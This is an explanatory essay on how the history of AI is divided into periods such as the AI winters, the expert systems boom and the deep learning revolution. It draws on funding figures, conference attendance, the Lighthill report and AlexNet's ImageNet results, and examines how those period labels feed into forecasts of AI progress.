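# How the division of AI history into periods shapes forecasts of AI progress

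## What it means to divide AI history into periods

Historians use the term periodization for dividing history into named periods with start and end dates. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named field of research after John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, which met at Dartmouth College in 1956. Histories of AI usually divide the time since then into a hopeful start, an "AI winter" in which funding and interest fell sharply, a boom in the 1980s, a second winter, and a long rise after 2012. Most authors credit that rise to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on data.

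A forecaster who writes that a third AI winter is due, or that progress will slow because the scaling era has ended, is treating the way AI history is divided into periods as evidence about the future.

| Period | Usual dates | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop |
| Early optimism | 1956 to early 1970s | Programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules; leading researchers predict human-level machines within a generation |
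| First AI winter | about 1974–1980 | Critical official reports and funding cuts in Britain and the United States |
| Expert systems boom | about 1980–1987 | Companies buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists; governments start large AI programmes |
| Second AI winter | about 1987–1993 | The expert systems market collapses |
| Deep learning | from 2012 | Neural networks make a breakthrough in computer vision and then spread through the field |
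| Scaling | from about 2020 | Developers improve models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) |
| Reasoning models | from September 2024 | Developers train language models to work through a problem at length before answering |

Accounts differ on several of these labels and dates. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) gives much the same history but extends the second winter into the mid-1990s and calls the 2000s the era of big data. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) dates the rise of deep learning to around 2010 and calls the two decades before it the rise of machine learning. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the first winter altogether in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM, and in a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), he extends the second into a two-decade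 slump. The year 2005 therefore belongs to a winter in Haigh's account, the era of big data in Senator's and the rise of machine learning in Mitchell's, while the standard chronology has no name for it.

### Grouping events after the fact

W. H. Walsh, a British philosopher of history, used the term "colligation" for putting separate events under one heading. To colligate an event is to locate it in a larger process that makes sense of it. According to a passage quoted in *W. H. Walsh's philosophy of history* (2011), historians want a narrative in which "every event falls as it were into its natural place". In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning report on British AI research, and the US Congress barred a military research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. An author who puts both events under the heading "first AI winter" has colligated them.

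Walsh took the word "colligation" from William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science. Kuukkanen, in *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, illustrates Whewell's idea with the orbit of Mars: an astronomer brings scattered recorded positions together under the conception of an ellipse. The astronomer can also use the ellipse to predict where the planet will be next month, but "the Enlightenment", one of Walsh's own examples of a colligation, supports no such prediction. Cebik, another philosopher whom Kuukkanen discusses, held that colligation adds a conceptual framework but no new empirical information. If so, calling the years 1974 to 1980 a winter gives a forecaster no new evidence.

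Kuukkanen also distinguishes the name of a biological species, which refers to a kind with many specimens, from "the Renaissance", which refers to a single individual to which particular paintings and scholars belong. People use "AI winter" as the name of a kind when they speak of the first, the second and a possible third, but whether these winters form a kind is an open question. Two episodes with the same name may have little else in common, so anyone who wants to count winters needs a definition that identifies one without relying on what historians have called it.

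The American philosopher Arthur Danto explained how some descriptions of events depend on hindsight. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything the moment it happens. This chronicler could record the day in 1618 when rebels in Prague threw imperial officials out of a window, but could not write "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618", because nobody yet knew that the war would last thirty years. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe an event by referring to later ones. "The deep learning revolution began in 2012" is a narrative sentence, and so is any sentence about the "first AI winter", since that name makes sense only after a second winter. Period names like these are retrospective labels, which nobody could have applied until later events had happened.

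Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, separates two reasons why a description may become possible only later. The future may still be open, as it was in Prague, or people may lack the concept, as when astronomers had photographs of black holes before anyone had the idea of a black hole. Both reasons apply to AI labels. In 1975 nobody could know how long the shortage of money would last, and nobody had the phrase "AI winter", which dates from the 1980s. Northcott also argues, against many of Danto's admirers, that neither reason sets history apart from science. For example, a biologist who watches a population split in two cannot tell for many generations whether a new species has begun.

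On that argument, applying a label in retrospect doesn't make it worse. But forecasters face a particular difficulty because they know how past periods ended and don't know how the present one will. A forecaster who compares today's boom with "the booms that ended in winter" has chosen those cases by their endings, which nobody can yet check for today's boom.

Philosophers also dispute whether the boundaries historians draw correspond to anything in the past. Realists hold that periods are structures that historians discover, while constructivists hold that historians make them and that the same facts always allow several divisions. Constructivists point out that period labels are numerous, that many are metaphorical, and that some historians have given up well-established ones, such as "the Scientific Revolution". A realist can reply that agreement among historians who reach their views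 freely and from varied backgrounds is some sign that a label fits. Kuukkanen grants this but notes that groupthink or a lack of imagination can also produce agreement.

The French medievalist Jacques Le Goff took a position between the two in *Periodization and Globalization*, the conclusion of his last book. He wrote that periods are a human invention, but one that must match the lives people actually lived if it is to have lasting value. By that standard, he argued, the Renaissance was only the last phase of a long Middle Ages, and he thought that history contained "few, if any, genuine revolutions". Woolf, in *Periodization*, quotes Le Goff's remark that dividing history is never "a neutral or innocent act", and adds the historian Robert Berkhofer's warning that period dates tend to become fixed, until they mean more to historians than a span of time. William Green's *Periodizing world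 history* (1995) traces the choice of periods to the historian's priorities, values and beliefs about what makes things change or stay the same.

For a forecast, it matters whether some measurable quantity behaves differently before and after a boundary between periods. The answer may depend on the quantity, and a forecaster can look for it without settling the general dispute about periods.

### Money, mood, people and capability

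The standard chronology of AI switches partway through from periods defined by funding to periods defined by technique. Haigh observes that histories by AI insiders, including Michael Wooldridge and Nils Nilsson, follow shifts in government funding, and the two winters and the boom between them largely reflect how much money was available. The later periods are named after techniques, such as deep learning, scaling and reasoning models. A reader who treats the whole list as a record of one quantity rising and falling is therefore mixing at least two.

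It helps to distinguish four things, two of which are money and mood. Money means research grants and corporate investment. Senator puts commercial spending on expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Mood means what people say about the field and how willing they are to be associated with it. Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990 and was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

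Researchers can count people and papers using membership lists, conference attendance and published proceedings. Senator counted the paper titles that mentioned large language models at AAAI, one of the field's main conferences, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Technical capability is what the systems can do, and researchers can track it by giving successive systems the same task.

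These four can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the AI field of a small country looked like this at two dates five years apart (all the figures are invented):

| | Year 1 | Year 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | £100 million | £60 million | down 40% |
| Newspaper articles praising AI | 500 | 150 | down 70% |
| Working researchers | 1,000 | 1,600 | up 60% |
| Error rate on a fixed speech-recognition test | 40% | 20% | halved |

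A historian who follows grants or newspaper coverage will call these years a winter, one who counts researchers will describe a growing profession, and an engineer with the test results will remember rapid progress. Researchers may remember the period as gloomier than the budget alone would suggest, because grants per head fell by more than 60%, from £100,000 to £37,500. The reverse could happen just as easily, with grants and headlines doubling while the error rate stayed at 40%.

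Something close to the invented case happened after 1986. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked that year, then dropped sharply and reached its low around 1999. Speech recognition improved greatly over the same years. In 1984, IBM's system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, consumers could buy software that produced usable transcripts of continuous speech on a personal computer. Neural networks advanced too, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR built digit recognition from Bell Labs into its commercial cheque-reading machines.

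IBM did not regard its speech group's work as AI, so attendance at AI conferences may understate how many people were working on problems now considered AI.

Le Goff thought that a periodization could apply only to limited areas of human civilization, and the second AI winter is a fair example. Haigh notes that South Korean AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the American boom was collapsing.

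### Five ways a period enters a forecast

The most familiar way to use a period in forecasting is to count it as a case. A forecaster chooses a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable to the present one, and then works out a base rate, which is how often something has happened in those cases. In the standard chronology, both earlier AI booms ended in winter, so the base rate is two out of two. Haigh's history of the 1970s removes one of those winters, which lowers the rate to one out of two. Senator also discusses the internet, which had growing pains after the hype of the late 1990s and then met or exceeded expectations. Including it in the reference class lowers the rate to one out of three. These choices reduce the estimate from 100% to 33% without any new fact about present-day AI. Senator does not rely on a count, and instead looks at how the expert systems boom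 resembles and differs from the present one. The paper describes three possible endings for the present boom: disillusionment, a slow deflation into realism, or a transformation that justifies the excitement.

Periods can also be a reason to discount optimism. Mitchell cited surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060, and contrasted them with a history in which confident predictions had repeatedly preceded a winter. Mitchell concluded in 2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue". That forecast has no date, so no run of good years could refute it. Mitchell also attributed the cycle to a poor understanding of intelligence and described four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. That argument could be judged on its merits even if there had been no winters.

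Forecasters who extrapolate a trend use periods less visibly, to decide where their data should start. Statisticians call the past data used to estimate a trend the estimation window. For example, if a test score rose by 2 points a year for eight years and then by 6 points a year for two, a forecaster who averages over the whole decade expects 14 more points in the next five years. Using the same arithmetic, a forecaster who believes that a new era began two years ago, and discards everything earlier, expects 30.

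Forecasts can also depend on when a period is said to begin. In the standard chronology, the expert systems boom lasted about seven years. If AI booms usually last that long, a boom that began with deep learning in 2012 should have ended in 2019, one that began with scaling in 2020 should end in 2027, and one that began with reasoning models in 2024 should end in 2031. The start date also matters to a forecaster who reasons from how long researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI. That forecaster will be much more pessimistic if the attempt began at Dartmouth in 1956 than if it began in 2012.

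Finally, some forecasters treat the end of an era as the start of a plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown in measured capability rather than a fall in funding or enthusiasm. One example is "The scaling era is over, so progress will slow." This conclusion follows only if the method that gave the era its name has stopped producing gains and nothing else will replace it. The second condition did not hold for speech recognition in the 1990s, when systems that learned from large collections of text kept improving after the market for hand-written rules had collapsed. It is more plausible when most of a field depends on one family of methods, as AI research now depends on large language models. Even then, developers may find another way to improve the same models, as they did with reasoning models in 2024.

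## AI winter: how a warning became a period

The phrase "AI winter" became known through a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. AI Magazine printed the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues. Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, described deep unease among people who had worked in AI since before the expert systems boom, and outlined a worst case for 1989.

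In that worst case, the Strategic Computing programme, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had announced in 1983, would collapse when its self-driving vehicles failed to move. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government attempt to build computers for AI, would fail, and so would every startup. Large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott said that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think it "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it".

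Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, added three other possibilities. The boom might continue, companies might go through a shakeout, or disillusionment might set the field back four or five years. He expected a shakeout among makers of AI hardware and expert systems, and thought government funding would hold steady or grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting, and pointed to biotechnology companies that had survived their own inflated claims.

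John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed one of the best-known expert systems, said people might misjudge which tasks AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how well the finished systems would perform. He doubted that disappointment over any of these would make funders withdraw.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. Large companies were filling their new AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. When those groups disappointed, he argued, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department. He also feared success, because startups and product development were drawing people away from science while money was plentiful.

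Throughout the transcript, the speakers treat the winter as a future event. An audience member asked about the 1970s, when DARPA dropped its speech-understanding research, but neither the questioner nor the panel called those years a winter. Ohlander replied that most of DARPA's AI programme had survived that cut, and put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

Later accounts have turned this discussion into a prophecy. In one widely read online summary, Schank and John McDermott, survivors of a winter in the 1970s, warn business leaders that enthusiasm has got out of control. The same summary later attributes the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. The warning is now described as predicting a chain reaction, with pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders.

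Minsky was not on the panel. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, only mentioned that they had both attended a seminar that week. John McDermott argued against the view the summary attributes to him, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Of the six speakers, only Schank came close to predicting a collapse. Anyone who relies on the retelling will think leading researchers predicted the bust because they had lived through an earlier one.

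### What happened after 1987

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. These were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, general-purpose workstations undermined them, especially those from Sun Microsystems. To that extent, the collapse was an ordinary case of cheap hardware displacing specialized hardware, and the competition would have hurt the manufacturers even if expert systems had met every expectation.

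Expert systems were hard to maintain. The computer manufacturer DEC used John McDermott's program XCON to turn customers' requirements into working configurations, and said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, particularly when a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. The programs were also brittle, because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make their rules obsolete. Still, the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

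Strategic Computing missed its most visible targets. DARPA had planned to spend $1 billion on the program over ten years and chosen three demonstrations: an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a self-driving vehicle for the Army. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. The agency's leaders then turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling.

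Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was unfolding "just as described" in Drew McDermott's worst case. Much of it was. The vehicle had failed, many startups were in trouble, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. The prediction about money is harder to match with the record, at least at first. The National Research Council gives these figures for US federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

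| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied research | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |
| All other agencies | 28 | 45 | 73 | 77.5 | 87 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Total funding rose 60% in 1986 and barely grew in 1987, but it did not fall in either of the first two years of the supposed winter. Insiders remember that Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI brutally. In these figures, the cut appears only in DARPA's funding for basic research, which fell 18% in 1988 while its funding for applied research grew.

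The table stops in 1988, and the later figures are patchy. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. A separate applied programme in intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. These categories don't match the earlier ones, so nobody can calculate from them how far total American AI funding fell. They do suggest that basic research was cut most, and that the cuts came later than the usual starting date of 1987 implies. Ohlander was right about the shakeout, and for about four years he was also right about funding.

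### How the 1970s became the "first" winter

The panelists used "the AI Winter" to mean a single event that had not happened. Later authors used the phrase for something in the past, but not all for the same thing. Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), a revision of a history he wrote in 1994, applies it to a decade of lost confidence that began in Britain in 1973 and affected the United States less. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook applies it to the slump that followed the boom of the 1980s.

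By 2014 the online encyclopedia article *AI winter* listed two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Accounts of the earlier winter also came to extend it beyond Britain. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) blamed the Lighthill report for a drastic reduction in AI funding "across the World". Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, thinks that online summaries did more than scholarly history to establish the 1970s winter. These texts are too few to date the change precisely, but they are consistent with a simple explanation, that writers placed a mainly British story before a mainly American one and called them the first and second winters.

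In 1971, Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked Lighthill for an outside view of AI. Lighthill presented his survey, which became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972), as a lay person's impressions after two months of reading. He divided the field into three parts: automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and the attempt to connect the two by building robots and general intelligent machines. He saw value in the first two but thought poorly of the third. He praised SHRDLU, a program that answered typed questions about a table of toy blocks, but added, "One swallow does not make a summer".

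The council published Lighthill's survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with the survey. Donald Michie, who ran the Edinburgh laboratory with the most to lose, objected that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too fast. In the United States, McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

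The case for an American AI winter rests partly on the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, also dates the amendment to 1969. Haigh instead stresses 1973 legislation aimed at DARPA in particular. If the pressure began in 1969, the winter is supposed to have started about five years later, and most chronologies count the years between as optimistic.

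DARPA had given a few laboratories large sums with few conditions. After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI programme, and the agency moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, a California institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey. DARPA also declined to extend its five-year, $3-million-a-year speech programme after a dispute about how to test the results. Hans Moravec, then a young roboticist at Stanford, later recalled talk at DARPA of cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

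There is good evidence that some laboratories lost money or freedom, but the causes are less clear. The usual explanation is that funders lost patience because researchers had made promises in the 1960s that they couldn't keep. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, two Finnish computer scientists, instead trace the winter to a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert that criticized early neural networks. Neither Michie's group nor SRI worked mainly on those networks, so writers who agree on the name may be describing different events.

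Archival research in Lighthill's papers complicates the British explanation. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council gave Lighthill early direction on a report that was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was concerned about costs. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

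Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. On this reading, Lighthill was applying a long-held belief to a new field, at the request of a funder that already had doubts. That would make Britain's funding cut weaker evidence for a general law that hype leads to collapse, because a costly laboratory and a sceptical reviewer could have led to much the same result in a field whose researchers had promised very little.

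In a letter of November 1982, Lighthill made the self-serving claim that the changes after the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". But a month earlier, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory was short of both.

### The case against a first winter

Haigh argues that historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories. Researchers at those laboratories gave the keynote talks and wrote the memoirs, so historians came to treat a bad decade for them as a bad decade for all of AI. To gauge the wider field, Haigh looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists.

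SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. It grew about 23% a year over that period, compared with about 19% a year between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

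Haigh's other source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. They had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age. By this measure, the mid-1960s would look more like a winter than the 1970s, when the standard chronology places one.

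Nilsson had reached a similar view. In *Boomtimes* (2009), a chapter of the same history of the field, he called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He wrote that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. Nilsson had worked at SRI, one of the laboratories that lost robotics money, so the cuts had affected him. However, *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The 'AI Winter'* (Faggella, 2015) quoted him as saying that early work had "stalled".

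Haigh's counts are good evidence against a general loss of interest in AI, but much weaker evidence about funding. People could join SIGART without having a research grant or even working mainly on AI, and the group's bulletin described a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Book mentions include attacks on AI, of which there were several in these years. Both measures are also poor guides to Britain, where the case for a winter is strongest. Most SIGART members were American, so membership could have tripled even if British AI research had collapsed.

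The growth in members can help explain why researchers remember money being scarce. If funding had stayed constant, SIGART's growth between 1973 and 1978 would have left 65% less money per member. Many members never applied for grants, though, so the real shortfall was probably smaller.

Annual figures for DARPA and Science Research Council spending on AI from about 1968 to 1982, adjusted for inflation and broken down by laboratory, would nearly settle the matter. The National Research Council has no such figures for the years before 1984, but it reports that DARPA funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" after 1969, while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew.

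This is the most direct evidence on American funding, and it supports Haigh and Nilsson. But the chapter relies on published accounts and interviews with leaders of research centres, and draws little from the funders' own records. It also doesn't report whether the money kept pace with inflation. US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a grant that stayed level in dollars lost about a third of its purchasing power.

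On present evidence, AI research contracted in Britain from 1974 to 1980, while a few American laboratories faced stricter conditions and some painful cuts. A forecaster who counts this period as a worldwide collapse of AI is relying on the weakest part of the historical evidence.

### When did the second winter end?

Hardly anyone disputes that AI was in trouble after 1987, but authors disagree about when the trouble ended. The 2014 copy of *AI winter* gives 1993, and later editors of the article moved the date to 2000. Haigh describes a two-decade slump that lasted until about 2010.

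Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, and part from what people mean by the end of a winter. Attendance at AI conferences reached its low around 1999, but according to Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, it recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Two authors using the same attendance figures will differ by more than ten years if one ends the winter at the low point and the other at full recovery. Book mentions give an even later date, because in 2010 they were at less than a third of their peak and still falling.

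Uncertainty about the end date makes it hard to say how long AI winters last. Counted from 1987, the winter lasted 6 years if it ended in 1993, 13 years if it ended in 2000, and 23 years if it ended in 2010. The longest estimate is almost four times the shortest, and there is only one well-supported winter to estimate from.

Some measures rose. South Korea's AI funding kept growing, and Haigh warns that English-language histories treat AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. Universities were also making AI a normal part of a computer science degree. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, offered AI only as an advanced option. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society recommended it for all students, though for just nine lecture hours.

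American AI-related patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. The National Research Council attributes some of that increase to changes in the rules on patenting algorithms. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general retreat by industry. They fit the council's observation that companies were building AI into larger products, where few customers would notice it.

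Prizes are a poor guide to the timing of AI's slumps. Two AI researchers won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1994, well into the slump, for work that began decades earlier. No one in AI won it from 1995 to 2010.

### A boom that the charts leave out

Like book mentions and conference attendance, drawings of AI's history as a curve leave out some of what was happening. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) collected 16 illustrations of AI's ups and downs from research papers, blogs and presentations. To compare them, they scored each curve on a scale from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest. On the combined chart, the years from 1995 to 2010 are mostly winter.

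None of the 16 illustrations shows a boom in the Semantic Web or in software agents. The Semantic Web was a plan to label information on the World Wide Web so that machines could interpret it. Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila set it out in a 2001 article that has received more than 30,000 citations. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, would use the labels to schedule meetings, find services or make purchases. The plan's knowledge representation and automated reasoning both came directly from traditional AI.

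To show that this was a substantial wave of research, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen counted search results. Google Scholar returned 463 items containing "Software Agents" for 1990–1994, 15,700 for 2000–2004 and 16,700 for 2005–2009. Some of that increase reflects the growing number of papers online. Google's book data are a useful check because they measure a phrase's share of all the words printed. In those data, the frequency of "Software Agents" rose ninefold between the early 1990s and the early 2000s.

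Their headline totals are weaker evidence of a boom than the growth over time. They report 3.41 million results for the Semantic Web, against 7.25 million for artificial intelligence. They also report 5.94 million for software agents, but their five-year counts for that term from 1970 to 2024 add up to only about 85,000, some 70 times fewer. The searches behind the larger figures probably picked up any document that contained the words somewhere. They call all their Google Scholar figures indicative.

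Pitkäranta and Hyvönen say the charts missed the boom partly because "artificial intelligence" had a bad name, so researchers described their work in other terms, as neural network researchers also did. The ACM's classification of computing research still files the Semantic Web under information systems. A boom in AI methods could therefore take place without appearing in any history of AI, because historians looked for work labeled "artificial intelligence".

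The method of combining the charts requires every curve to reach both +10 and −10, so a mild dip can look as severe as a collapse. The 16 illustrations are also unlikely to be independent, since people who draw such charts tend to learn the story from earlier ones. Their agreement that 1995 to 2010 was a winter shows that the story is well known, but adds little evidence that it is true.

The Semantic Web did not achieve its original aim, and few people now use the kind of agents its founders described. But interest in software agents faded slowly. Google Scholar's count for 2020–2024 was only 18% below its peak, a much smaller fall than the one in discussion of expert systems. A list of AI booms based on the standard charts will leave out this case, in which high expectations went unmet but no general collapse followed.

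The table sets both winters against money, mood, people and capability.

| | 1974–1980 | From 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cuts in Britain and in US robotics and speech research; DARPA support for three leading laboratories largely continued; no yearly series | US federal total still rising in 1988; DARPA's information sciences budget down 37% from 1991 to 1996; South Korean funding up |
| Mood | Loss of confidence in Britain; mentions of AI in books rose | Mentions in books down by more than two-thirds by 2010; researchers avoided the name "AI" |
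| People | SIGART membership up from 1,241 to 3,500 between 1973 and 1978 | Conference attendance fell until about 1999 and recovered fully in the early 2010s; AI teaching expanded |
| Capability | A program for diagnosing blood infections; speech systems that aimed at a vocabulary of 1,000 words | Dictation software for personal computers, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words by 1997 |

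## The deep learning revolution: a break or a change of name

In most histories, the deep learning revolution of 2012 follows the second winter. The label combines three claims: that progress suddenly sped up around 2012, that a new method was responsible, and that the older approach to AI turned out to be wrong. The first claim is largely true of image recognition. The second is mostly false, and the third depends on which older approach the speaker means.

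### The size of the jump

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton introduced in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 an annual contest used part of it, with about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if the right one was not among them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and won by almost ten percentage points.

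All but the last of the figures below come from the organizers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The last comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Best entry | Error rate | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
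| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

Some accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, but that figure is for a version trained on extra data. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, measures jumps like this in years of progress at the earlier rate. The trend from 2010 to 2011 pointed to an error rate of 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet beat that by 7 points, or about three years of progress. According to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, the jump is four years if the trend is a straight line in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is straight in the reciprocal. The group prefers these two scales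 because cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

All three figures fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so AlexNet was a modest jump by that standard. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, which covers 37 technological trends, found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years.

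However, the earlier trend consists of only two data points, and a small change in how it is calculated reverses the conclusion. If the trend includes 2012, when the older methods stalled, their average rate of progress halves, and the jump becomes about 8, 10 or 13 years of progress on the three scales.

For a forecaster, the years after 2012 matter more than the jump itself. In relative terms the error rate fell faster in 2014 and 2015 than it had in 2012, so the pace of progress had changed as well as the level. Suppose that three forecasters in late 2012 had tried to predict the winning error rate for 2015:

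| Belief about 2012 | Method | Forecast for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet is a fluke | Continue the 2010–2011 relative rate from 25.8% | 18.1% |
| AlexNet is a single jump | Continue the 2010–2011 relative rate from 16.4% | 12.6% |
| A new era has begun | Continue the 2011–2012 relative rate from 16.4% | 4.2% |

The actual figure was 3.57%, so the forecaster who believed in a new era would have done best by a wide margin. But that forecast would have been risky because it relied on a single year's data. In 2015 the same rule would have predicted 1.4% for 2017, when the winner scored 2.25%.

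Some of the later improvement probably came from greater effort. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in its first three years combined, and 36 in 2014. It also measured only one skill, and in speech recognition the change came earlier. In a Communications of the ACM column on the years between the booms, Haigh repeats the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2009 Microsoft project in which Hinton and two students took a few months to match a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. The year 2012 is therefore a good date for a break in computer vision, but a less precise one for AI as a whole.

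### An old method with new data and hardware

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type of network that detects the same small patterns in every part of an image and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones. The network learns these patterns during training instead of having its designers specify them. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each of the network's parameters contributed to an error and adjusts them all slightly. AlexNet had 60 million parameters. The Toronto group trained it on graphics processors, which perform many calculations at once, and used dropout, a recent technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't come to depend on a few of them.

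Apart from dropout and the graphics processors, most of this dated from the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, was using a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a sociological history of neural networks, quotes a computer vision researcher's account of the conference session where Krizhevsky presented the result. In this account, Li asked LeCun whether the winning models really differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were "exactly the same".

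The witness wrongly recalled that AlexNet had 100 million parameters, and his error rates for the other entries are slightly off. LeCun was exaggerating too, since dropout was new. But the main point holds, because the largest changes since the 1980s were in data and computing power. LeCun's early postcode research used 9,298 images, and the ImageNet contest had about 130 times as many. In 2009 researchers showed that graphics processors could train neural networks up to 70 times faster.

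The shortage of data also helps explain why other researchers had lost interest. From the 1990s many preferred support vector machines, which learn the boundary that best separates two classes and performed very well on small datasets. The same witness recalled LeCun visiting his laboratory with a ten-layer network that did no better than the alternatives. LeCun replied that there wasn't enough data.

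Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, traces ImageNet to WordNet, a database that George Miller and others at Princeton began in the 1980s. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. Li's team took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, collected photographs from the web and paid online workers to check the labels. On this account, the great success of machine learning depended on people organizing knowledge by hand, which is close to what deep learning is supposed to have made unnecessary.

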